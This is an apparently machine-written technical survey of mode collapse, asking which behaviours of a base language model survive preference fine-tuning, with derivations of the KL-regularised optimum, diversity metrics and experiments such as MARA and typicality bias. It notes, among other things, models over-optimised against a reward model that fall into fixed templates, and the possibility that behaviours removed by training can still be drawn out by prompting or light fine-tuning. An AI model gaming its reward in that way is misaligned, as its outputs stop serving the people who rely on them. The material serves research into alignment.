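# Which behaviours of a pretrained language model survive preference fine-tuning

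## What is trained, and what counts as surviving

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a news report, a love letter or a forum argument roughly as the people who write them would. In post-training, developers use example answers and judgements of the model's own answers to turn it into an assistant. The assistant follows instructions far more reliably than the base model, and its answers to any one question tend to be more alike.

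Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces the term to generative adversarial networks, which sometimes generated only a few of the kinds of example in their training data. A viewpoint that no longer appears in a language model's answers may have vanished from the model, or the right prompt may still bring it out. The difference matters to a novelist who wants ten different drafts and to a developer who hopes that training has removed a harmful behaviour.

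### A model as a distribution over responses

A model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one at random in those proportions. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

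where π stands for the model. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore come out differently. A setting named temperature controls how differently: at 1 the program samples from the probabilities as the model computes them, at lower values it favours the likelier tokens, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest.

A base model given the prompt "Is it wrong to eat meat?" might continue with a philosopher's argument from animal suffering, a rancher's defence of the trade, a joke, a balanced summary of both sides, or more exam questions. Each of these continuations belongs to a different mode, which is a recognisable cluster of responses that share a style, a viewpoint, a persona or a way of solving the problem. Where the boundaries between modes fall depends on the purpose. Two essays against meat, one about suffering and one about the climate, belong to the same mode if modes are defined by viewpoint,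 but not if they are defined by argument.

Suppose the even-handed paragraph made up 10% of the base model's responses and makes up 97% of the assistant's. The philosopher's and the rancher's answers are now among the remaining 3%. Both are still possible, but a user who asks the question once is very unlikely to see either.

### How post-training moves the distribution

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage. Developers collect example responses, written by people or by other models, and train the model to reproduce them. Because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, making some responses more likely makes others less likely. If every example answers moral questions with an even-handed paragraph, other kinds of answers become less likely even though no one has judged them bad.

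Preference fine-tuning works from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to a prompt and choose the better. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices, so that it gives any response a single score. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process can end in text that scores well and reads badly, because the reward model is only an approximation of the raters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, the model from which preference fine-tuning starts. The quantity that training maximises, averaged over prompts, is

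E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

Here r is the reward, π the model being trained and π_ref the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from π. The penalty has weight β, and a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

The average is taken over what the trained model writes, so the penalty for abandoning a mode is small. If the even-handed paragraph has a probability of one in ten under the reference model and training makes it the only kind of answer, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) uses β = 0.05, a value taken from earlier work. With that β, the penalty is 0.12 units of reward. Dropping one mode that held a tenth of the probability, and spreading its share over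 the others in proportion, gives a penalty of about 0.005. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal solution of the formula still leaves some probability on every response that the reference model could give.

The reference model is usually the model after SFT, as it was for Kirk and colleagues. The penalty therefore protects only the variety that remains after SFT.

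*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can pursue the same goal by training directly on the preference pairs. The method, known as DPO, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Two correct solutions earn the same reward however different they are. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that RLVR has its own practices for regularisation, and some developers leave the penalty out altogether. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the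 developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, left it out of the reinforcement learning stage for the version that reasons at length before answering. That version went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, so a finished assistant may show the effects of several methods.

### Three tests of survival

A mode survives by default if it still appears when the prompt asks for no particular style, viewpoint or persona. This is the strictest test, and most measurements of diversity use it. The rancher in the example above barely passes it.

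A mode survives on request if a prompt can bring it out. The prompt may be an instruction ("answer as a cattle rancher would"), a few examples of the kind of answer wanted, or a setting in which that kind of answer is natural. Researchers call a model's ability to follow such prompts steerability. The form of the prompt matters because a model can fail when given an instruction but succeed when given examples.

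A mode survives in recoverable form if no known prompt produces it, but light further training or a direct change to the model's activations (the numbers it computes between prompt and response) does. This test is the hardest to judge, because training can teach a behaviour as well as uncover one. Karouzos and colleagues report that a second round of SFT on broader data brought back a median of 40% of the diversity that an earlier round had removed from Olmo 3. The second round used about 2.2 million examples, which is enough to teach diversity from scratch. A convincing recovery would need far less training than it would take to teach the behaviour to a model that never had it.

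Further training does not always restore diversity that a model has lost. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that standard reinforcement learning algorithms fail to do so in a simplified setting where the model only picks from a fixed list of answers. The paper's remedy is to average the weights of two versions of the model.

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people using different tests for whether a behaviour has survived. Someone who samples an assistant fifty times and sees only one kind of answer will report that the others are gone, while someone who tries a cleverer prompt and immediately gets one of the others will report that nothing was lost.

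### Measuring variety

Researchers cannot read every response a model might give, so they score a sample. Kirk and colleagues took 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They scored each set of 16 and averaged the scores to get diversity per input. They also scored a pool of one response per prompt to get diversity across inputs, which shows whether a model writes in the same way whatever the prompt.

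Lexical diversity counts distinct words and word sequences, corrected for length. It can be high even when a model repeats one idea in different words. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the lexical score of one Olmo 3 line rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Semantic diversity is meant to fix this. A separate network turns each response into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs, so it depends on which differences the embedding captures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper on creative writing, tracked the emotional arc of stories and the type of opening. It found collapse in both, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity, which earlier work had evaluated using lexical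 and embedding scores. A third score, logical diversity, uses a classifier to label whether statements from two responses contradict each other or follow from each other, and counts contradictions as variety. It doesn't distinguish a range of opinions from inconsistency.

The Vendi score measures semantic diversity as an effective number of modes. It uses the similarities between all pairs of responses to compute how evenly the variation spreads over independent directions. For sixteen responses, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 16 if they are all unrelated. Fifteen copies of the even-handed paragraph plus one unrelated polemic score about 1.3, so a rare mode adds little to the score.

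All these scores count mistakes as diversity, so training that stops a base model from going off topic lowers its score. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* therefore proposes counting only responses above a quality threshold, a measure it calls effective semantic diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the result, preference-tuned models retain more diversity by this measure than the raw scores suggest.

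For problems with checkable answers, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves each of two problems in 30% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@16 is above 0.99. A second model that always solves one of the problems and never the other scores 0.50 on both measures, so it looks better on a single attempt and much worse on sixteen. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* documents a similar pattern in practice, with pass@1 rising during SFT while pass@k falls and does not recover under later reinforcement learning. But pass@k doesn't measure variety of methods, since sixteen correct solutions by one method score the same as sixteen by different methods. Where few answers are possible, a model can also score well at large k by guessing.

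Sample size limits all of these measures. A mode with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of samples of sixteen outputs, so its absence from a sample of that size is good evidence that it has become uncommon, but not that it has disappeared.

### How the question arose

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 blog post by a researcher who writes as Janus and was then at the AI company Conjecture, compared two publicly available OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". When asked whether bugs are real, davinci gave varied replies. text-davinci-002 replied in nearly identical words each time, even at temperature 1, that the question has no single answer, and it often put more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci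 spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily towards 97. Attributing the number to a fair die in the prompt did not remove the bias.

Janus then tried raising the temperature to get more varied answers. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the text became nonsense before any new sensible answers appeared, so training had done more than sharpen the old distribution uniformly. Janus also altered a response halfway through and let the model continue. The continuation often adapted to the change for about a sentence and then returned to the original ending, once word for word. Janus called such endings attractors.

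The same post also contains less-remembered evidence of survival on request. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 produced random numbers that were more evenly spread than davinci's. The model also seemed unable to describe the shapes of the letters of the alphabet, but it did so fairly accurately after Janus gave it a few varied descriptions as examples.

Janus corrected the explanation in the title after several sources said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The correction appears at the top of the post and separately as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. In the comments there, readers pointed to a new description in which OpenAI said it had used SFT on human demonstrations and on model responses that labellers had rated seven out of seven. Jan Leike of OpenAI added that those responses came from a mix of previously trained models, with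 very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned the habits by imitating their responses, but outsiders could not check this.

Janus did have two cases from actual reinforcement learning, both involving models that OpenAI had trained too hard against a reward model. The appendix to OpenAI's paper on learning to summarise from human feedback shows one such model writing its summaries to a single peculiar template, misspellings included. The other case was an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model rewarded for positive sentiment that ended its stories in a wedding party whatever the prompt.

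A few months later another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared three related models: code-davinci-002, the base model; text-davinci-002; and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The RLHF model did not share the preference for 97, and across four random-number prompts the three models had no consistent order from most to least collapsed. Janus had also emphasised a story in which the narrator kept walking out early, but the older base model davinci ended it that way in six of ten attempts. The post argued that RLHF should cause less collapse than SFT because its KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, and SFT has no such penalty. This argument is weaker when the starting point is itself an SFT model.

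The evidence was thin, as the post acknowledged, and most of it concerned the probability of a single number. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 wrote rhyming, sentimental verse whatever the instructions, and that measuring the randomness of individual tokens could miss this, since a model's stories can take many different turns, each uncertain, and still all end with a wedding. An addendum noted that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had since shown that RLHF made that model's probabilities less well calibrated.

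Blog posts about commercial models could not settle the matter, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company had trained them. Kirk and colleagues trained their own models, starting from LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter base model from Meta, and applying SFT and then RLHF on the task of summarising Reddit posts. For a single post, the RLHF model's summaries were much less diverse than the SFT model's, both lexically and semantically, but there was no meaningful difference in logical diversity. The RLHF model's summaries were also slightly less diverse across different posts. Kirk and colleagues present this finding across posts as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF pushes a model towards one style of writing regardless of the input.

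Kirk and colleagues also drew 16 summaries for each post from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across posts, these summaries were at least as lexically and semantically diverse as those of the SFT model, so the reward model's scoring cannot account for the whole loss of diversity, and something in the reinforcement learning contributed. They also raised β, the weight of the penalty, expecting diversity to rise and quality to fall. Quality did fall, but so did diversity per input, which should not have happened if the penalty simply kept the model close to the SFT model.

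The study has limits that later citations tend to omit. It compared RLHF with SFT but not with the base model, so it does not show how much SFT had already removed. The diversity results come only from summarisation. In early trials on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences. They suspected this was because the measures suit short texts and RLHF models tend to write long ones.

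In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) followed a series of models through a controlled pipeline. They distinguished a model's uncertainty about the next token from the variety of its finished responses, which the blog debate had conflated, and found that SFT and the reward-based stage affected the two differently. Studies since then have attributed mode collapse to different causes. Karouzos and colleagues report that earlier work on creative tasks pointed to the reward stage, work on storytelling to DPO, and work on reasoning to SFT, and that none of it had separated the effect of the training method from that of the data.

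There are now four explanations of why some behaviours survive preference fine-tuning and others do not. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the training objective is responsible, because under common settings the distribution that maximises it is already concentrated on few modes. A second explanation attributes the outcome to the training data, so that a model narrows to the range of its examples and comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this. Sinha and colleagues look instead to the course of training, in which responses that are slightly more frequent at the start receive larger updates and so become more frequent still. Finally, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training elicits and refines one of them,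 the Assistant. The other characters would then remain in the model but go unused.

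## First view: the training objective decides

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that preference fine-tuning would often produce a model with one dominant kind of answer even if the developer had unlimited computing power, accurate judgements and an algorithm that always found the best solution. On this view, such a model often scores highest on the training objective, so better optimisation would only bring training closer to it, and the remedy is to change the objective.

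### The distribution that maximises the objective

The argument rests on an exact result. Fix a prompt x and divide the objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, by β. This doesn't move the maximum. Writing out the divergence gives

E[ r(x, y)/β − log π(y | x) + log π_ref(y | x) ]

where the average runs over responses sampled from the trained model π. The first and last terms combine into the logarithm of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). These products do not sum to one over all responses, but dividing each by their total, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution:

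π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The average above then equals log Z(x) − KL( π ‖ π* ). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only distribution that maximises the objective. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) recommends thinking of the whole procedure as an attempt to match the target π*.

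Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute, but it cancels when one response is compared with another:

log [ π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) ] = log [ π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] + [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] / β

The relative probability of two responses therefore depends on their probabilities under the reference model, the difference between their rewards, and β. Because rewards are always divided by β, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards.

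### Small differences in reward

The ratio of two responses' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If the reference model makes two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the higher-reward response becomes about seven times as likely as the other. With β = 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes as a common setting, it becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

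A larger example uses both parts of the formula. Suppose a user asks for a poem about the sea, and the reference model writes rhyming verse 70% of the time, free verse 25% of the time and a prose poem 5% of the time. For simplicity, assume there is only one possible poem of each kind. The reward model gives the prose poem a score of 1.2 and the other two 1.0 each.

| Mode | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.01 |
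|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyming verse | 1.0 | 70% | 69% | 53% | 0.000003% |
| Free verse | 1.0 | 25% | 25% | 19% | 0.000001% |
| Prose poem | 1.2 | 5% | 6% | 28% | over 99.99999% |

At β = 1, training changes almost nothing. At β = 0.1, the three modes are more evenly spread than in the reference model, so the objective does not always narrow a model. At β = 0.01, effectively only the prose poem remains. The output is less varied at β = 1 than at β = 0.1, so Kirk and colleagues' odd finding that a heavier penalty lowered diversity does not by itself contradict the formula.

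Two responses are equally likely at the optimum when β equals the gap in their rewards divided by the gap in their log probabilities under the reference model. For the prose poem and the rhyming verse, this happens at about β = 0.076. Lowering β past that value makes the better-scored form more likely than the familiar one. The paper checked this rule in a simulation with a hundred possible outputs, where two good modes had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and the reference model favoured the lower-scoring one. The rule predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.13. In training, the mode favoured by the reference model was still more likely at β = 0.15, but the higher-scoring mode was more likely at 0.10.

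The same arithmetic can also favour the majority. If raters slightly prefer familiar text, so that the rhyming verse scores 1.05 and the others score 1.0, its share at β = 0.01 rises from 70% to 99.7%.

### Equal rewards

When two responses earn the same reward, the last term of the ratio vanishes and they keep the proportions they had in the reference model. In every column of the table, rhyming verse is 2.8 times as likely as free verse, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are normal in RLVR, where rewards are usually 1 or 0. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* counts this as a second route to collapse, because if one of several correct answers is much more likely than the others under the reference model, it is also much more likely at the optimum.

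Dymetman analyses the same case but describes the result more favourably. As β falls towards zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. Of all distributions that are always correct, this is the closest to the reference model. The two accounts agree on the mathematics but judge the result by different standards. The filtered model may look collapsed next to an even spread over all correct answers, but it has lost only wrong answers relative to the model that training started from.

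The second comparison is evidence against this view as an account of RLVR. Dymetman's formulas give the share of correct answers at the optimum. If the reference model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and β is 0.1, a model at the optimum solves it in 99.6%. The share rises for every problem that the reference model can solve, so pass@k should rise for every k. Yet several teams have found that pass@k at large k falls during RLVR, sometimes below that of the base model. Those models cannot have reached the optimum of an objective with a KL penalty.

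Dymetman reports that developers who leave out the penalty argue that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without it, the objective has infinitely many best solutions. For example, a model that always gives one correct answer scores as well as one that gives every correct answer in its original proportion. The objective then rules out wrong answers, but something else determines how often the model gives each correct one.

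### Preference collapse

RLHF derives rewards from the preferences of people who disagree. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the share of raters who prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. The difference r₁ − r₂ is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers y₁. If 51% of raters prefer y₁ and 49% prefer y₂, the difference is about 0.04.

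Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, begin with this 51-to-49 split. With no penalty, the best solution is to give the majority's answer every time. Earlier work had blamed lopsided opinions in language models on reward models that overfit, or on fitting many people's preferences with one reward function. Xiao and colleagues show that the problem remains even with a perfect reward model, one that matches the split exactly.

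Even with the KL penalty, the trained model does not generally reproduce the raters' split. At β = 1, its odds between two answers at the optimum are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, so it matches the raters only if the reference model was indifferent. Suppose the reference model favours the first answer by 99 to 1 and 70% of raters prefer the second. The trained model still gives the first answer about 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and describe it as the loss of minority opinions, but in this example the model rarely gives the answer that most raters prefer.

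A smaller β weakens the reference model's influence and exaggerates the raters' split. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, a 51-to-49 split among raters becomes 69 to 31 in the fine-tuned model at β = 0.05 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see how unevenly reference models distribute probability. For most pairs, the reference model put nearly all the probability on one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect this is because a response's probability shrinks exponentially with its length, so two responses of different lengths can have vastly different probabilities. This makes the result weaker evidence about viewpoints. Any particular long essay is improbable, but the opinion it expresses may be common because thousands of other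 essays express it too.

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the average of −log π(y | x), which is high when a model spreads its probability widely. The optimal solution then matches the raters' split exactly. Applied directly, the method made OPT-1.3B write gibberish. Perplexity, which is low for fluent text, rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model is unreliable on them. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the entropy bonus only for text to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and used the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere.

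With β = 1, this version reduced the mismatch between Llama-2-7B's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on the scale used. The entropy of Llama-2-7B's output also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79. Producing varied text is a separate goal from matching raters' preferences, and a better training target for matching preferences did not make the text more varied.

### Would a different penalty help?

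The standard penalty, KL( π ‖ π_ref ), is the reverse KL divergence, which textbooks call mode-seeking. They call the forward KL divergence, KL( π_ref ‖ π ), mass-covering because it averages over the reference model's responses and grows without limit if the trained model's probability for any of them approaches zero. Replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL therefore looks like an easy way to protect variety.

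*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives what happens at the optimum after the swap:

π*(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / ( Λ − r(x, y) )

Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference proportions. As β falls, Λ approaches the highest reward, the denominator for the best response shrinks towards zero, and that response gets nearly all the probability. In the poem example at β = 0.01, the prose poem gets 95%, rhyming verse 3.5% and free verse 1.2%.

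One mode still dominates, but much less than under the standard penalty. The other modes' shares shrink roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially, so a hundred poems would probably include all three kinds. The paper's claim that forward KL does not preserve diversity is therefore right about the default behaviour but too strong for the rarer modes.

The textbook contrast between reverse and forward KL comes from a different problem, approximating a complicated distribution with a simple one. A single bell curve fitted to two peaks will fit one peak under the reverse KL and spread across both under the forward KL. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly will do so under either, and in that case only the target's shape matters. Xiao and colleagues reach a related conclusion about f-divergences, a broad family that includes both versions of KL. Whichever f-divergence is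 used as the penalty, the reference model's imbalance still multiplies into the result.

Some researchers think the choice of divergence matters more. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have concentrated on reverse KL and largely overlooked other f-divergences as a way to stop pass@k from falling. Dymetman cites experiments in which forward KL and a related measure improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

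Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two uses of forward KL. It can be a penalty that measures distance from the reference model, or the training objective itself, measuring distance from a target built from the rewards. When it is the objective, the model loses score for every part of the target it fails to cover. *Beyond Mode Collapse* takes this second approach. It uses the rewards of a group of sampled answers to build a target over them, then trains the model towards that target with an approximation of forward KL.

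Researchers still disagree about whether a language model can match its target. Dymetman argues that it often cannot, and that the reverse KL causes harm in those cases. A model can easily learn to produce one correct answer token by token, but to reproduce the filtered model it must assign the right probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge. Some models provably cannot do this, even for simple checks.

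His demonstration uses three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model he trains chooses each token based only on the one before, so its choice of the last token cannot take the first into account. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. When he fitted the same kind of model to the filtered model by forward KL, it stayed much closer to the original variety, but only 39% of its sequences were correct, against nearly 100% for the collapsed model. Real language models can use all the preceding text, and it is unknown how far they fall short of their targets.

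### Changing the rewards

If the optimum causes collapse, changing the rewards to spread out the optimum should make the model's outputs more varied, even with the same algorithm, data and starting point. The researchers who made the collapse argument tested this with a method they named mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA).

The developer first sets a threshold for a good enough reward. Among the sampled responses above it, the one that the reference model finds likeliest becomes the anchor, z. Every response y above the threshold then receives a new reward:

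r(x, z) + β · [ log π_ref(y = z | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

The added term exactly cancels the reference model's preference for the anchor, so at the optimum all responses above the threshold are equally likely. Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards. In the poem example, with a threshold of 1.0 and β = 0.01, the reward for free verse rises from 1.0 to 1.01 and the reward for the prose poem drops from 1.2 to 1.03. Each of the three poems then has a third of the probability.

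The drop for the prose poem shows a drawback of MARA, which is that differences in quality above the threshold no longer count. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual responses rather than of modes, so a mode with many possible wordings still gets more of the total probability than a mode with few.

In the simplest test, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to reply with a random choice of 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was right. Under ordinary training at a range of β values, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers in all but one run. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split while still learning the format.

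MARA's success here supports the view, but the failure of ordinary training does not fit it well. Equal rewards should have left 1 and 2 in their original proportions. Most collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The rest settled on 2, and the formula cannot explain that at all. Something during training pushed these models past the optimum.

The second test used open-ended conversation. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and sampled ten answers to each of a set of creative prompts. They tried MARA with both kinds of KL penalty and compared it with RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

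| | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct answers out of ten | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.17 | 4.0 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.9 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.6 | 0.193 |

MARA raised quality and, when used with the forward penalty, also raised the number of distinct answers. Semantic diversity fell under every method, and MARA did not recover it. A reward threshold can only preserve the kinds of answer that reach it, so some of the lost diversity may have come from low-scoring answers.

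The third test was in drug discovery, where chemists use language models that write molecules as strings of characters. Variety is useful here because each evaluation is expensive and a repeated molecule wastes one. Given 10,000 evaluations, an established method called REINVENT found on average 6,569 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80 on one task, and 6,834 with MARA added. Structural diversity was about the same. The gains were similarly modest on a second task, and at some other settings REINVENT found slightly more molecules without MARA.

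The results support a limited version of this view. Changing the objective changes which responses survive, and the effect is large when there are two possible answers but modest in realistic tasks.

### Nonzero probability

One objection is that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse altogether. At the optimum, every response the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, so *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the trained model can never become deterministic or confine itself to a few responses.

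The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, at least for anyone who uses the model. At β = 0.01 in the poem example, rhyming verse and free verse together have a probability of about one in 25 million, so no user will ask often enough to expect to see either. According to the same paper, the solution concentrates near the highest-scoring responses as the penalty weight approaches zero, which is mode collapse in the ordinary sense.

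The objection is right that a mode can vanish from a model's default behaviour while the optimum keeps it fully available to anyone who asks. The formula applies to each prompt separately. When a user asks for a rhyming poem, the reference model's probabilities and the rewards both change, so the optimum for that prompt may consist almost entirely of rhyming verse.

### How close training comes to the optimum

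The case for this view is strongest at small values of β, where training is also least likely to reach the optimum. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies a response's odds by about 10⁸⁷. With that advantage, a response that the reference model produces once in 10⁸⁰ attempts would be more likely at the optimum than one it produces nearly every time. But the model is trained only on responses that it samples, so the rare response would never appear in training.

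Samples are small in practice. In the MARA conversation experiment, the model wrote fifteen responses to each prompt, five in each of three passes through the data. A rare mode would seldom appear among them, and when it was absent, it could become more likely only if training on other prompts happened to favour similar responses. Models in use therefore lie somewhere between the reference model and the optimum, and the formula does not determine where.

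Stopping training early keeps a model closer to its starting point. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to have done this, but object that it only reduces the bias, since training still moves the model towards the same lopsided target. Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that developers must tune the KL penalty to counteract it.

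Dymetman also repeated his three-token experiment with a model that could match the filtered model exactly. At small β the model still collapsed, because the steep early gains from correctness pushed it towards a single answer before it could get near the optimum. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β avoided much of the collapse. Both runs had the same objective and optimum, so the difference came entirely from the path that training took.

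## Second view: the training data decides

The formula for the optimum takes the rewards and the reference model as given, but raters' comparisons determine the rewards, and the example answers in SFT shape the reference model. Other language models now often write those examples. On the second view, behaviours survive post-training if raters prefer them or if they appear in the examples, so a developer who wants different behaviours to survive would have to change the comparisons or the examples.

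### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from findings in psychology. People tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters bring these habits to their work, they will favour the more familiar of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by its log-probability under a base model. The reward then has two parts:

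r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. At the optimum, the reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). That factor now contains exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already in the formula gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

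where ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally good responses the last factor is constant, so any positive α makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same effect.

Suppose the three kinds of sea poem in the earlier example are equally good. Without the bias, rhyming verse, free verse and the prose poem keep their shares of 70%, 25% and 5%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 88%, 11% and 0.5%. If α is four times β, rhyming verse rises to 99.4% and the prose poem appears about once in 540,000 poems.

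The bias can also outweigh real quality. When the prose poem had a reward advantage of 0.2, lowering β below 0.076 made it more likely than rhyming verse. If raters have a typicality bias with α above 0.076, no value of β makes the prose poem more likely, because it loses more reward for being unusual than it gains for being better. As with preference collapse, a perfect reward model doesn't help.

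The single exponent is correct only if the same model represents what raters find familiar and serves as the reference for the KL penalty. Raters' sense of the familiar presumably resembles the base model, while the KL penalty usually measures distance from the model after SFT. If the two models differ, the optimum multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by the base model's raised to the power α/β. Raters would then pull the model towards whatever is common in ordinary text, even where SFT had moved it away.

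### Evidence for the bias

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which response the raters had found more helpful from the difference in average log-probability per token. The coefficient on this difference, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Across all 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

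Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness scores, so this test did not match the pairs on correctness. Part of the effect may therefore arise because good answers are more probable than bad ones. In one dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged the responses, so that result reflects a language model's preferences rather than human ones.

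The HelpSteer result is stronger but has a related weakness. The answers are matched on correctness but not on clarity, grammar or organisation. A muddled answer can be factually right, and a base model will probably assign it a lower probability than a clear one. Some of the regression's familiarity effect may therefore be a legitimate preference for better writing. Training on these preferences pushes the model towards typical text whatever the raters' reasons, so this weakness matters less for explaining which behaviours survive than for choosing a remedy. A developer who corrected for typicality would also remove some of the reward for clear writing.

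### From tokens to whole responses

The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole response, but the regression used the average per token, which is the total divided by the number of tokens, T. Using the per-token average in the formula changes the exponent to 1 + α/(βT).

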